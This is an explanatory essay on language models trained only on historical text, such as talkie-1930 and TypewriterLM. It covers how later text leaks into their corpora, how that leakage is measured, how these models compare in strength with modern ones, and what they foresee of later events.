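Nobody published digitally in 1930, so a machine has to transcribe every page from a scan. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) works letter by letter and makes many mistakes, which slow the language model's learning. Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in an image and write out text. They are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into the transcription.

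An OCR system trained on modern text can insert modern words into a document from 1925, presumably because it predicts likely text as well as reading the letters. Where a word is smudged, it may fill in whatever usually appears there in the text it learned from. Checking the catalogue would not catch this leak, because the document really does date from 1925. The talkie team publishes no examples or counts of these insertions, so it is hard to judge how common they are. The team is building its own OCR system for old documents and plans to transcribe the corpus again.

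Even a faithful transcription can contain modern additions. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a vintage model of classical Chinese with a target cutoff of 1840, the year usually given for the start of the First Opium War. Twentieth-century editors added modern punctuation to all of its training text, so the cutoff applies only to the wording.

Cleaning up bad transcriptions can also remove useful content. The pipeline for *Wieszcz-XIX*, the set of Polish models, drops longer lines in which fewer than 55% of the words are alphabetic. This removes garbled text, but it also removed 52% of all the digits, along with price lists and tables that a model would need to forecast an economy.

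### How later text gets in

Builders usually start from the dates in library catalogues. Many leaks of later text happen because a catalogue date is correct for the work but not for everything printed with it.

An old book can bring later text into the training data, most simply through a new preface. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface in its 1960 edition. If the catalogue lists that edition under 1925, the date of the original work, the new preface is included too. Footnotes can add much more later text. Liu found one Chinese medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Translations can also be misdated. One source library for *Wieszcz-XIX* classified its books by the period of the original work, which let in 79 translations so recent that they are still in copyright.

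Some texts have the wrong date. Old Chinese texts in open collections rarely carry dates, so Liu's first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, shares his surname with the Liang dynasty of the sixth century, so the rule classed his collected works as ancient. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except stray material from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Catalogue dates for Western books are more reliable but can still be wrong. Work on the Polish corpus turned up 13 scans of modern editions in the Internet Archive's lending collections, none of which could be identified as modern from the archive's date field.

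The leaks that Luo and colleagues traced came from serials. A catalogue may date a journal or an annual report by the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so its volumes from after 1913 could pass TypewriterLM's filter. One of those volumes describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the model gave that year when asked, though the day it gave didn't match the one in the volume. An earlier version of TypewriterLM correctly explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source is the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789 and was still being published when Congress passed the act. The source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, has not been found.

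According to an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the Ranke-4B team drops documents when the source's date is uncertain and uses the latest date when several are possible. The second rule should exclude a serial that ran past the cutoff if its record gives both its first and last years, but it also discards the volumes published before the cutoff.

Libraries and scanning companies add their own text, such as ownership stamps, donor notes and web addresses. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". This leak is harmless, but it shows that a model can reproduce a phrase that appears in thousands of files even when it can barely recall a historical event.

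### What talkie knew about Roosevelt

Talkie-1930's best-known leak is more serious. When the model was asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, its answer gave Franklin Roosevelt, a term of 1933 to 1937, and three acts: the National Recovery Act, dated 1933, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, both dated 1935. All three correspond to real laws, although Congress passed all of them in 1933. Nobody in 1930 could have worked out the names of the acts, though a reader might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president.

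Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier model with 7 billion parameters in their main text, but to the released model with 13 billion in the caption. The released model has the same kind of leak in either case. Levine and colleagues write that it knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and Luo and colleagues recorded its chat version dating the New Deal to 1933.

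### Filters and their false alarms

The talkie team had tried to prevent this with a classifier that looks for anachronistic n-grams, short runs of words, and rejects whole documents. For GPT-1900, the corpus page on Hugging Face describes three rules aimed mainly at physics:

- Reject any document with an unmistakably later term, such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor".
- Reject a document that refers to years after 1900 five or more times.
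- Reject a document in which three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation", occur together.

Rules like these keep out a mislabelled physics textbook but would rarely catch a mislabelled novel. They can also remove genuine old text. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, a popular American novel of 1888, is set in the year 2000 and could easily fail the rule about dates. This is a problem for research on foresight, because the discarded documents may include predictions people made at the time.

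*Wieszcz-XIX* gives the fullest account of such false alarms. The Polish press of 1914 mentions people with the surname Stalin. A loan agreement of 1908 schedules repayments until 1968, and a comic story of 1905 takes place in 1953. In one encyclopedia, the OCR turned 1289 into 1989. The builder read many of these passages and settled on a rule that combines several kinds of evidence. A word such as "gestapo" is enough to exclude a document. Later dates count only when a document contains several of them and also uses spellings that became standard in 1918. A further check after training estimated that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus was later text from the transcribed library. The higher figure includes every work whose author or translator lived past 1918, so it is probably much too high.

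Liu rebuilt the Chinese corpus with help from a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which classified 9,643 books by title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters. It labelled 164 as later than 1840 and 245 as modern critical editions. It could not date another 825, which Liu left out. The model's hindsight is useful here and does no harm because only its labels affect the corpus, whereas the text a transcription model writes goes into the corpus itself.

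### Tokenizer and training

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Luo and colleagues borrowed a modern tokenizer's rules for the first rough split into words, but built their own list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches the chosen size. On historical text, common old words become single tokens. A ready-made modern tokenizer would include tokens for words such as "internet" that don't appear in the training text. The model couldn't learn much from those unused tokens, so the risk of leakage is small, but they waste space and leave old words split into more pieces. Liu avoided the problem by giving each Chinese character its own token.

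Training then works as it does for any language model, except that text is scarce. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of computing power. Talkie-1930 and Ranke-4B both have exactly 20. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5, so Luo and colleagues made up the difference by training on the corpus 2.59 times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens. Liu trained on the Chinese corpus almost five times. Repetition gives a model more chances to learn rare facts, but it also repeats every leaked page.

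### Teaching the model to answer

Most tests need a model that answers questions, which it learns to do in post-training. The usual examples for this stage come from present-day people or modern language models, so they can reintroduce the modern knowledge and habits that the builders kept out of the earlier training data.

Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on pairs of instructions and responses made from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then used direct preference optimisation. Talkie wrote answers to new prompts, a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged them, and training made the better answers more likely. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern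 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The judge doesn't write any of talkie's answers, but it still influences them. The 7-billion-parameter version came out of this stage writing in listicles, a format more typical of the web than of 1930. Later facts could get through too. If talkie produced two answers about 1936 and only one named the right president, a modern judge would probably prefer that one, and training would strengthen a faint leak of later knowledge. The team acknowledges the influence on behaviour and hopes to use vintage models as judges once they are good enough.

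Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach, which they call lexical grounding. Suppose *p* is a passage from before 1914, V(*p*) is the set of words in it, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". They accept an answer *y* only if

every word of *y* is in V(*p*) ∪ A

and every number in *y* also appears in the passage. A program checks each answer and allows for word endings, hyphens and scanning errors. This produced 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, to which they added 30 longer dialogues. Half of the dialogues came from debates in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with the speakers' original words as the answers.

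To get more examples, they trained the 1913 base model to write a question for a given answer, then ran it on a large stock of answers that had already passed the word check. After another filter, 287,860 pairs remained.

Modern models still played a part. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, which people then reviewed, and language models helped choose which pairs to keep. The word check covers only vocabulary, so it could miss a modern idea expressed in older words. Every word in "a moving clock runs slow", for example, is older than relativity. Such an answer could pass only if the source passage happened to contain the same words, so the risk is small. The strictness seems to do little harm in practice. The version trained on the larger set followed instructions about as well as talkie on three of four measures, with roughly half as many parameters.

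In the other two projects, Göttlich and colleagues report fine-tuning Ranke-4B only on text from before each cutoff, while Luo and colleagues report training GPT-1900 on answers that modern models had written freely.

### Measuring leakage

Searching the finished corpus for words from after the cutoff year is a weak check if the filter used the same words. In Liu's rebuilt corpus, nearly all the names on the filter's list were gone, but a second search with different markers found prefaces from the 1840s, notes by Japanese editors dated as late as 1928, and at least four whole books that were probably too late. Those four books made up 0.05% of the corpus.

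Another way is to question the model. Luo and colleagues built a test called HISTORY-EVENT from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Each question describes an event and asks what it was and when it happened. They removed descriptions that contained a year, and then events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, couldn't date correctly, which left 1,744 questions. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard requires the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard requires only the detail.

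The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model trained on Victorian British texts. "LIMA" is the version of TypewriterLM trained on the small set of examples, and "Self-Instruct" is the version trained on the large set.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
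| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
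| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If a model could not have scored above zero anyway, its zeros in the columns for later events don't show that its corpus excludes those events. TimeCapsuleLLM failed on every earlier event under the strict standard, so it would presumably have failed on the later ones even if its corpus had covered them extensively.

A rough calculation shows how much each zero is worth. Suppose a tenth of the later events had leaked into the corpus, and that the model recalled them as well as it recalls earlier ones. The expected number of strictly correct answers would be:

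0.1 × recall before the cutoff × number of later events

For the instruction-tuned talkie, that is 0.1 × 0.345 × 1,025, or about 35. It got none, which is good evidence against leakage on that scale. For the base version of TypewriterLM, the figure is 0.1 × 0.009 × 1,168, or about one, so its score of zero is almost no evidence either way. The calculation also overstates the test's ability to detect leakage, because leaked events usually appear in far fewer documents than earlier ones and a model is less likely to retain them.

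The test can miss knowledge of later events. Talkie scored zero under the strict standard, although its developers had already found that it contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Under the relaxed standard, it recalled about nine later events, but some of those may be lucky guesses because the question describes the event. Recall of later events under this standard tripled from 0.3% in the base version to 0.9% in the instruction-tuned one, while recall of earlier events rose sixfold. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from talkie's greater ability to answer questions, not from facts that the judge passed on to it.

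The third method measures surprise and needs no answers. A vintage model should find descriptions of events after its cutoff harder to predict. Liu tested this on the annals of the Qing dynasty, a year-by-year record that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. For each period, Liu divided the vintage model's surprise per character by that of a modern model, to allow for passages that are hard for any model. The result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, which is 1.38 times as high. Four modern models tested the same way stayed between 0.99 and 1.01.

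The model lacks later knowledge, but the curve rises gradually rather than jumping at 1840, from 0.95 for the 1790s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the dynasty. The rise begins early because most of the corpus's material on the Qing comes from court chronicles that end in 1820. Officials compiled the next reign's chronicles in 1856, after the cutoff.

Surprise also rose after 1840 in models whose training text did not end that year. It rose by 9% both in Liu's failed first model and in another whose training data included the annals, and by 20% in a model trained first on modern Chinese and then on an imperial library of the 1780s. A rise in surprise is therefore not enough to establish when a model's training text ends.

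Liu then ran a controlled experiment with two smaller models trained on the same corpus, except that one also received the later court records and some later books, an addition of 2.7%. For events before 1820, the two models' surprise was almost identical. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, surprise was higher in the model without them, and the gap reached 10% to 20% from the 1840s on. This suggests that the method measures how much of a period's written record was in a model's training data. It can reveal that a large body of text is missing, but a few stray volumes would hardly change the curve.

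Only one of Liu's tests caught the contamination in the failed first model. Liu gave the model the names of the Qing emperors' reigns in order, up to the one that began in 1821. The model's top prediction was the first character of the next reign's name, which dates from 1851. The rebuilt model ranked that character 203rd. Even this test would not detect the later material that remains in the rebuilt corpus.

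When a model produces a suspicious fact, researchers can search the training text to see whether it came from there, as Luo and colleagues did for Czechoslovakia. They have released their data, so other researchers can repeat the search. Talkie's corpus was not public when the model came out, though Levine and colleagues planned to share it, or at least the scripts to rebuild it. Until they do, nobody outside the team can find out which documents talkie learned about Roosevelt from.

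## How much weaker is a model trained on old text, and why?

Leaked text can make a vintage model look better at foresight than it is, while poor training can make it look worse. If talkie-1930 fails to foresee an invention from 1935, the books available in 1930 may not have contained enough to work it out, or talkie may be a weak model. To tell which, a tester has to know how well the model answers questions that don't depend on the date.

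### The modern twin

Levine and colleagues measured the handicap with talkie's web-trained counterpart, which they call its modern twin. Its text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the training of each model took:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Talkie scored about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. That half of the gap doesn't show that Talkie is a weaker model, because it isn't supposed to know about later events, such as who became president.

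Levine and colleagues suspect that the other half comes from bad transcription and the subjects that old books cover. The filter may also have left in questions that are less obviously unfair. Ankara became the capital of Turkey in 1923, so a question about the capital would pass a 1930 filter, but most of talkie's older books would name Constantinople. Test writers also tend to ask about facts that people still care about, and those facts appear often on the web. Smith and colleagues found a similar effect with scholarly references, which models recall better when they belong to a well-covered topic.

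Comparing talkie with its twin is fair, but it understates talkie's handicap. The twin stopped training after the same amount of computation as talkie, whereas a developer with the whole web available would have kept training. The gap between talkie and a good modern model of its size is therefore wider than the gap between the twins.

### Damaged text

Talkie's developers show the text their model receives for a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which "emerald green" has become "e^merald ^reen". Errors like this waste training on predicting random symbols, and they damage the context the model uses to predict the next word.

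To measure how much poor transcription weakens a model, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 tests. With human transcription set at 100%, conventional OCR text had a "learning efficiency" of 30%. This rose to 68% after the text was cleaned with regular expressions, which are search-and-replace rules for patterns such as stray symbols.

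Levine and colleagues describe the 30% as a share of performance for a given amount of computation, not a share of questions answered correctly, and this could mean either of two things. If performance means the improvement over guessing, and a model trained on clean text scores 45% on a four-choice test (20 points above chance), its counterpart trained on raw OCR would score 31% (6 points above chance). But "learning efficiency" more often refers to the computation needed to reach a given score. In that case, the model trained on raw OCR would need 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3 times as much computation as the one trained on clean text, and the model trained on cleaned OCR would need about 1.5 times as much.

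The choice between these readings affects how much of talkie's remaining gap transcription can explain. Talkie seems to have learned from cleaned OCR, since its developers hope to close the rest of the gap by transcribing the corpus again. If cleaned OCR lowered performance by a third on every kind of test, talkie should also trail its twin clearly in language understanding, and it doesn't. The second reading, a 1.5-fold loss of computation, fits better, but that loss is small on the developers' charts, which span five powers of ten. Transcription could still matter more for knowledge than for language, because a reader can guess a garbled "the" from the surrounding words but not a garbled date or surname.

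Cleaning can remove only some kinds of damage. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*) cleaned the Harvard scans that supply nearly all of TypewriterLM's corpus and part of talkie's. They rejoined words split at the ends of lines, deleted pages that had been scanned twice, and removed page numbers and running headers that interrupted sentences continuing onto the next page. The collection shrank from 242 billion tokens to 217 billion. They deliberately left misread letters uncorrected and did not retranscribe any volume.

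Luo and colleagues instead kept a Harvard book only if its transcription had a quality score above 92 both before and after processing, which gives cleaner text but less of it. Damage can also be very uneven, which makes an average error rate misleading. In a small sample of scanned Polish text for *Wieszcz-XIX*, only 0.68% of characters were wrong in the legible passages, but 45% of the passages were too garbled to correct.

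### Modern questions in old prose

A vintage model may also do badly because the test is written in unfamiliar English. Luo and colleagues checked this with HellaSwag, a test in which the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the real ending from four options. Guessing scores 25%.

They first used keywords to remove questions that depended on knowledge or culture from after 1800. This left 5,362 of the 10,042 questions, on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. Then they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite questions in older prose and an older setting while keeping the difficulty the same. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 questions. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and includes two modern models, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 2025.

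| Model | All questions | Filtered by topic | Rewritten in older prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie-1930, base | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, except for a small but statistically significant gain for talkie. Changing the prose had a much larger effect. GPT-2 XL lost 7.0 points and Qwen3-4B lost 12.2, while GPT-1900 gained 3.7 and TypewriterLM gained 3.8. Talkie's 1.1-point gain was not significant. These differences are approximate because the last two columns cover different numbers of questions. The team ran its significance tests, however, on the same 2,048 questions in both forms.

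Rewriting the questions raised TypewriterLM's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's. This is good evidence that style matters, because a simple change in difficulty should have moved all the models' scores in the same direction. But the change in the gap between the two models overstates the effect on a vintage model. TypewriterLM's deficit fell from 30.0 points to 14.0, and three quarters of that change came from Qwen3-4B getting worse. TypewriterLM's own gain of 3.8 points is the better estimate of how much modern prose had lowered its score, and it is still large for a model that was only 11.2 points above chance before.

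The style of a test text can also make a vintage model look stronger than it is. On scanned Polish text of the period, the largest model in *Wieszcz-XIX*, with 349 million parameters, scored 1.150 bits per byte (lower is better). Bielik-1.5B, a modern Polish model more than four times its size, scored 1.577. On period texts transcribed in modernised spelling, the scores were almost equal, at 1.091 and 1.109. Spelling isn't the only difference, since these texts were literary works and the scans were mostly periodicals. But much of the smaller model's advantage on the scans probably came from familiarity with old spelling and scanning errors, rather than a better understanding of the period.

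### Size, period and amount of text

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy part and a harder part called Challenge. Guessing also scores about 25% on this test.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 1875 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
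| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900, base | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930, base | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie needs eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL to match it on HellaSwag, though talkie does better on school science. Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters and beats it on every benchmark.

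Luo and colleagues take TypewriterLM's ARC-Challenge score, which is close to GPT-2 XL's, as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability". That seems too generous, because both models score only about three points above chance. The three smallest vintage models score below chance on the same test. If one of them failed to anticipate a discovery, that would be almost no evidence of what the text of its time implied.

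The table can't separate the effect of the period from the effect of size, because the larger vintage models also have later cutoffs. Michael Hla, the developer of GPT-1900, gives benchmark scores for models trained on text from different periods:

| Training text | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1900 | 0.140 |
| Before 1905 | 0.163 |
| Before 1964 | 0.190 |
| Modern web text | 0.260 |

The scores rise as the cutoff gets later, but unevenly. Moving the cutoff from 1900 to 1905 adds 0.023, and moving it another 59 years, to 1964, adds only 0.027. Five years of books can hardly improve a model almost as much as the next 59, so the models probably differ in something besides the cutoff, such as the amount of text or how clean it is.

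More than half of the total difference is between text from before 1964 and the web. By 1964 books already covered most of what schools now teach in science, including the structure of DNA. So new facts probably explain less of this gap than the kind of writing found on the web, which is full of explanations, worked answers and quiz questions. That would fit the study by Ruis and colleagues, in which question-and-answer sites had an outsized influence on reasoning.

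Tests can also miss facts that a base model has learned. Talkie's strict recall of events from before its cutoff rose about twelvefold after instruction training, and it is very unlikely to have learned most of those events from the old reference books used in that training. A low score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that its training text lacked the facts.

### Going over the same books again

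Nobody can produce more text from 1900, so a developer who runs out has to repeat the existing text or train a larger model on it. To compare these options, we can use *Wieszcz-XIX*, in which Szymon Kocur trained three models of different sizes on the same Polish corpus. Each model went through the corpus twice, and he measured its prediction error (loss) on unseen text after each pass. The second pass lowered the loss by 0.093 to 0.119 nats per token. Moving from the smallest model to the middle one lowered it by 0.196, and moving from the middle one to the largest lowered it by 0.232, about twice as much as the second pass did.

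Training the larger model was also a better use of computing time. The model with 107 million parameters scored 3.009 nats after one pass and about 17 hours, while the model with 47 million parameters scored 3.101 after two passes and 18.4 hours. About half of the gain in the second pass came from the last part of training, when developers gradually shrink the adjustments to the weights, so repetition itself may have helped even less.

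A larger model is not a complete answer either. The best-known formula for predicting how well a language model will do, called the Chinchilla scaling law, is:

loss = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β

Loss is the average surprise per token, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. The formula adds the effects of size and text as separate terms, so halving the text should raise the loss by the same amount for a large model as for a small one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that having less text raised the loss more for larger models. Making a vintage model ten times larger without finding more books should therefore improve it less than the formula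 predicts.

Training a model too many times on the same text makes it worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text, and its predictions of new text improved at first and then got worse. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training passages at the expense of patterns that carry over to other text.

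Weight decay is a partial remedy. It pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, so that mainly the patterns that recur survive. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value of 0.1. With suitable settings, eight to sixteen passes over the text were worthwhile. TypewriterLM made 2.59 passes at the usual value, so it may have some room for improvement. The gain would probably be modest, because TypewriterLM had about 7.5 tokens of text per parameter, not counting repeats, while the largest model in the experiment had only 0.14.

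Kim and colleagues got more out of the same text by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They combined this with weight decay, repeated passes over the text and larger models, and estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to do equally well. That figure is an extrapolation to models of unlimited size and number, but they also trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. Xu and colleagues tried a simpler change, also training the model on copies of each passage with random words hidden, and estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

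If the full factor of 5.17 applied to TypewriterLM, its 54 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 280 billion, slightly more than talkie's corpus. But the experiments were on a far smaller scale, and they measured how well a model predicts more text of the same kind. Better training can't supply the journal articles that TypewriterLM's corpus lacks or the price tables that cleaning removed from the Polish corpus, and a test of foresight may depend on those pages.

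### The distance to a frontier model

The leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, but Moonshot AI's near-frontier *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, released in October 2026, is known to have 2.8 trillion parameters, about 215 times as many as talkie. It builds on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap in computation per token is therefore smaller than 215-fold, but the parameters not used for a given token can still store facts. Kimi-K3.1-Pro can also take in a million tokens at once. TypewriterLM can take in only 8,192, which limits how much later evidence a tester can put in its prompt.

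The gap in training text is harder to measure. Talkie was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Kim and colleagues note that developers who want a small, cheap model now use as many as 2,000. At that rate, a model of talkie's size would train on 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times what talkie had. One specialised collection alone, a set of mathematical web pages that Kim and colleagues used, contains 73 billion tokens, more than TypewriterLM's entire training corpus.

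Vintage models have also had little training in reasoning. Modern developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its existing K3 model much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of fields at once, without repeating the basic training. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), the score on a broad index of ability rose from about 44 to about 55.

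Talkie's later training mostly taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it still follows instructions poorly. Luo and colleagues found that, under strict marking, it met 22.6% of the requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Of the four main vintage projects, only GPT-1900 has had much training in solving problems. A vintage model may therefore fail to draw a conclusion from its training text because nobody has trained it to reason at length.

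Levine and colleagues estimate that a corpus of more than a trillion tokens would be enough to train a vintage model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so even if the plan works, the model will be about four years behind today's best models.

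## What could it foresee of later events and the later economy?

A weak model may give the right answer a relatively high probability even when it can't generate that answer, so researchers first looked for foresight in the probabilities. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", used talkie-1930's probabilities to calculate how surprising each one was in bits per byte, and averaged the scores by decade. The average rose for events after the model's 1930 cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

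Luo and colleagues applied the same idea to the 2,344 events in their HISTORY-EVENT test, scoring each description together with its year. The table gives each model's average surprise for events before and after its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
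| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Talkie's average rose by 0.467 bits per byte. For a 100-byte description, that lowers the probability by a factor of about 2^47, or roughly a hundred trillion.

Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, served as the baseline. Its surprise stayed roughly flat from decade to decade and fell slightly for recent events, probably because the web has more text about them. So later twentieth-century events aren't harder to predict for a model trained on text about them.

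### What goes into a surprise curve

Much of the rise in surprise after the cutoff comes from the loss of recall, so the rise is a poor measure of a vintage model's foresight. A model has often read about the events before its cutoff, and its surprise at them is low because it recalls them. TimeCapsuleLLM, the model that could not correctly date a single earlier event, has the smallest rise of the six in the table. It had very little recall to lose, so its small rise is not evidence of foresight.

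Llama's surprise rose by 42% for events after its own cutoff in 2023, about as much as talkie's did, although Llama's events were at most two years past its cutoff and talkie's were up to 95 years past. The 42% is a rough figure because it rests on only 38 events. But it also suggests that the ratio doesn't mainly reflect foresight, since a much stronger model with a much shorter horizon should then have done far better than talkie.

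New names and words also add to the rise. If we reword a report of the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as "Russian engineers send up a small moon that circles the earth", some of the surprise should disappear, though the event is the same. The year adds surprise too, because text from before 1914 hardly ever mentions 1957. The modern newspaper style of the descriptions can't explain much of the difference between events before and after the cutoff, because it raises a vintage model's surprise at both.

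Names may also explain the shape of talkie's curve. Hitler, Stalin, Churchill and Roosevelt were all in the newspapers by 1930, so descriptions of the next two decades contain many familiar names. Leaked text about the Second World War may have lowered the scores for those decades further. By the 1960s most of the politicians were new, and so were dozens of countries. Once nearly all the names are unfamiliar, they can't raise the score much further, so the curve would level off. If the curve measured how hard events were to forecast, it would probably be higher for the 2000s than for the 1960s.

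A forecast compares things that might happen. To get one from these models, a tester could score "Japan attacks the United States" against "The United States attacks Japan", which use the same words. If the first sentence scored three bits lower in total, the model would be assigning it odds of 2³, or eight to one, over the second, though some word orders are more common for reasons unrelated to war. Neither the talkie nor the TypewriterLM results include comparisons with events that didn't happen. Levine and colleagues call their curve "an early attempt" and plan to test how forecasting improves with model size and worsens with distance in time.

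### Talkie's answers about war and the year 2026

The chat version of talkie can also make predictions in words. In an answer that The Decoder published, it called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had turned to peaceful pursuits. But it added that Europe still had "smouldering animosities" which a spark could set off "at any moment", and it named Japan's quarrel with China and Italy's with Yugoslavia as possible causes of war.

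Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy joined in the invasion of Yugoslavia ten years later. These are good guesses, and talkie could have based them on the press of the 1920s, which covered both disputes at length. It could also have picked them up from the leaked text about the war. The flashpoints that The Decoder lists do not include Germany's eastern border, where the European war began.

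It is hard to mark an answer like this right or wrong. "Unlikely, but at any moment" fits whether or not another world war came. Even a clear "no" wouldn't tell us much, because a sensible forecaster in 1930 might have put the chance of another world war within ten years at 30% and still said "no" if forced to choose. A useful test would be to ask the model for probabilities on a few hundred questions with specific dates, then check whether the events it rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. Nobody appears to have published such a test for talkie.

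Talkie predicted that in 2026 Europe would have a billion people and be criss-crossed by iron railways, and that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. It also predicted that "winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London."

Talkie's figure of ten days in its forecast for 2026 was already out of date in 1930. The German liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929, and the airship *Graf Zeppelin* had been carrying passengers across it since 1928. The forecast was presumably outdated because much of talkie's training text is decades older than its cutoff, which is only the date of the latest text it could include. Someone reading the latest newspapers in 1930 might therefore have foreseen things that talkie fails to predict.

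Talkie's figure of a billion Europeans seems to be a different kind of mistake. Europe's population roughly doubled in the nineteenth century, from about 200 million to about 400 million, and was somewhat over half a billion in 1930. Another doubling would have brought it to about a billion by 2026, but the actual figure is about 750 million. Talkie may not have got its number this way, but extending the trend was a reasonable method, even though it gave the wrong answer here.

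### Income a century on

Trends work better for income. Suppose someone in 1930 had read everything in print and wanted to know how much richer the average American would be in 2026. If income per head grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, the answer is:

income in 2026 ÷ income in 1930 = (1 + *g*)^96

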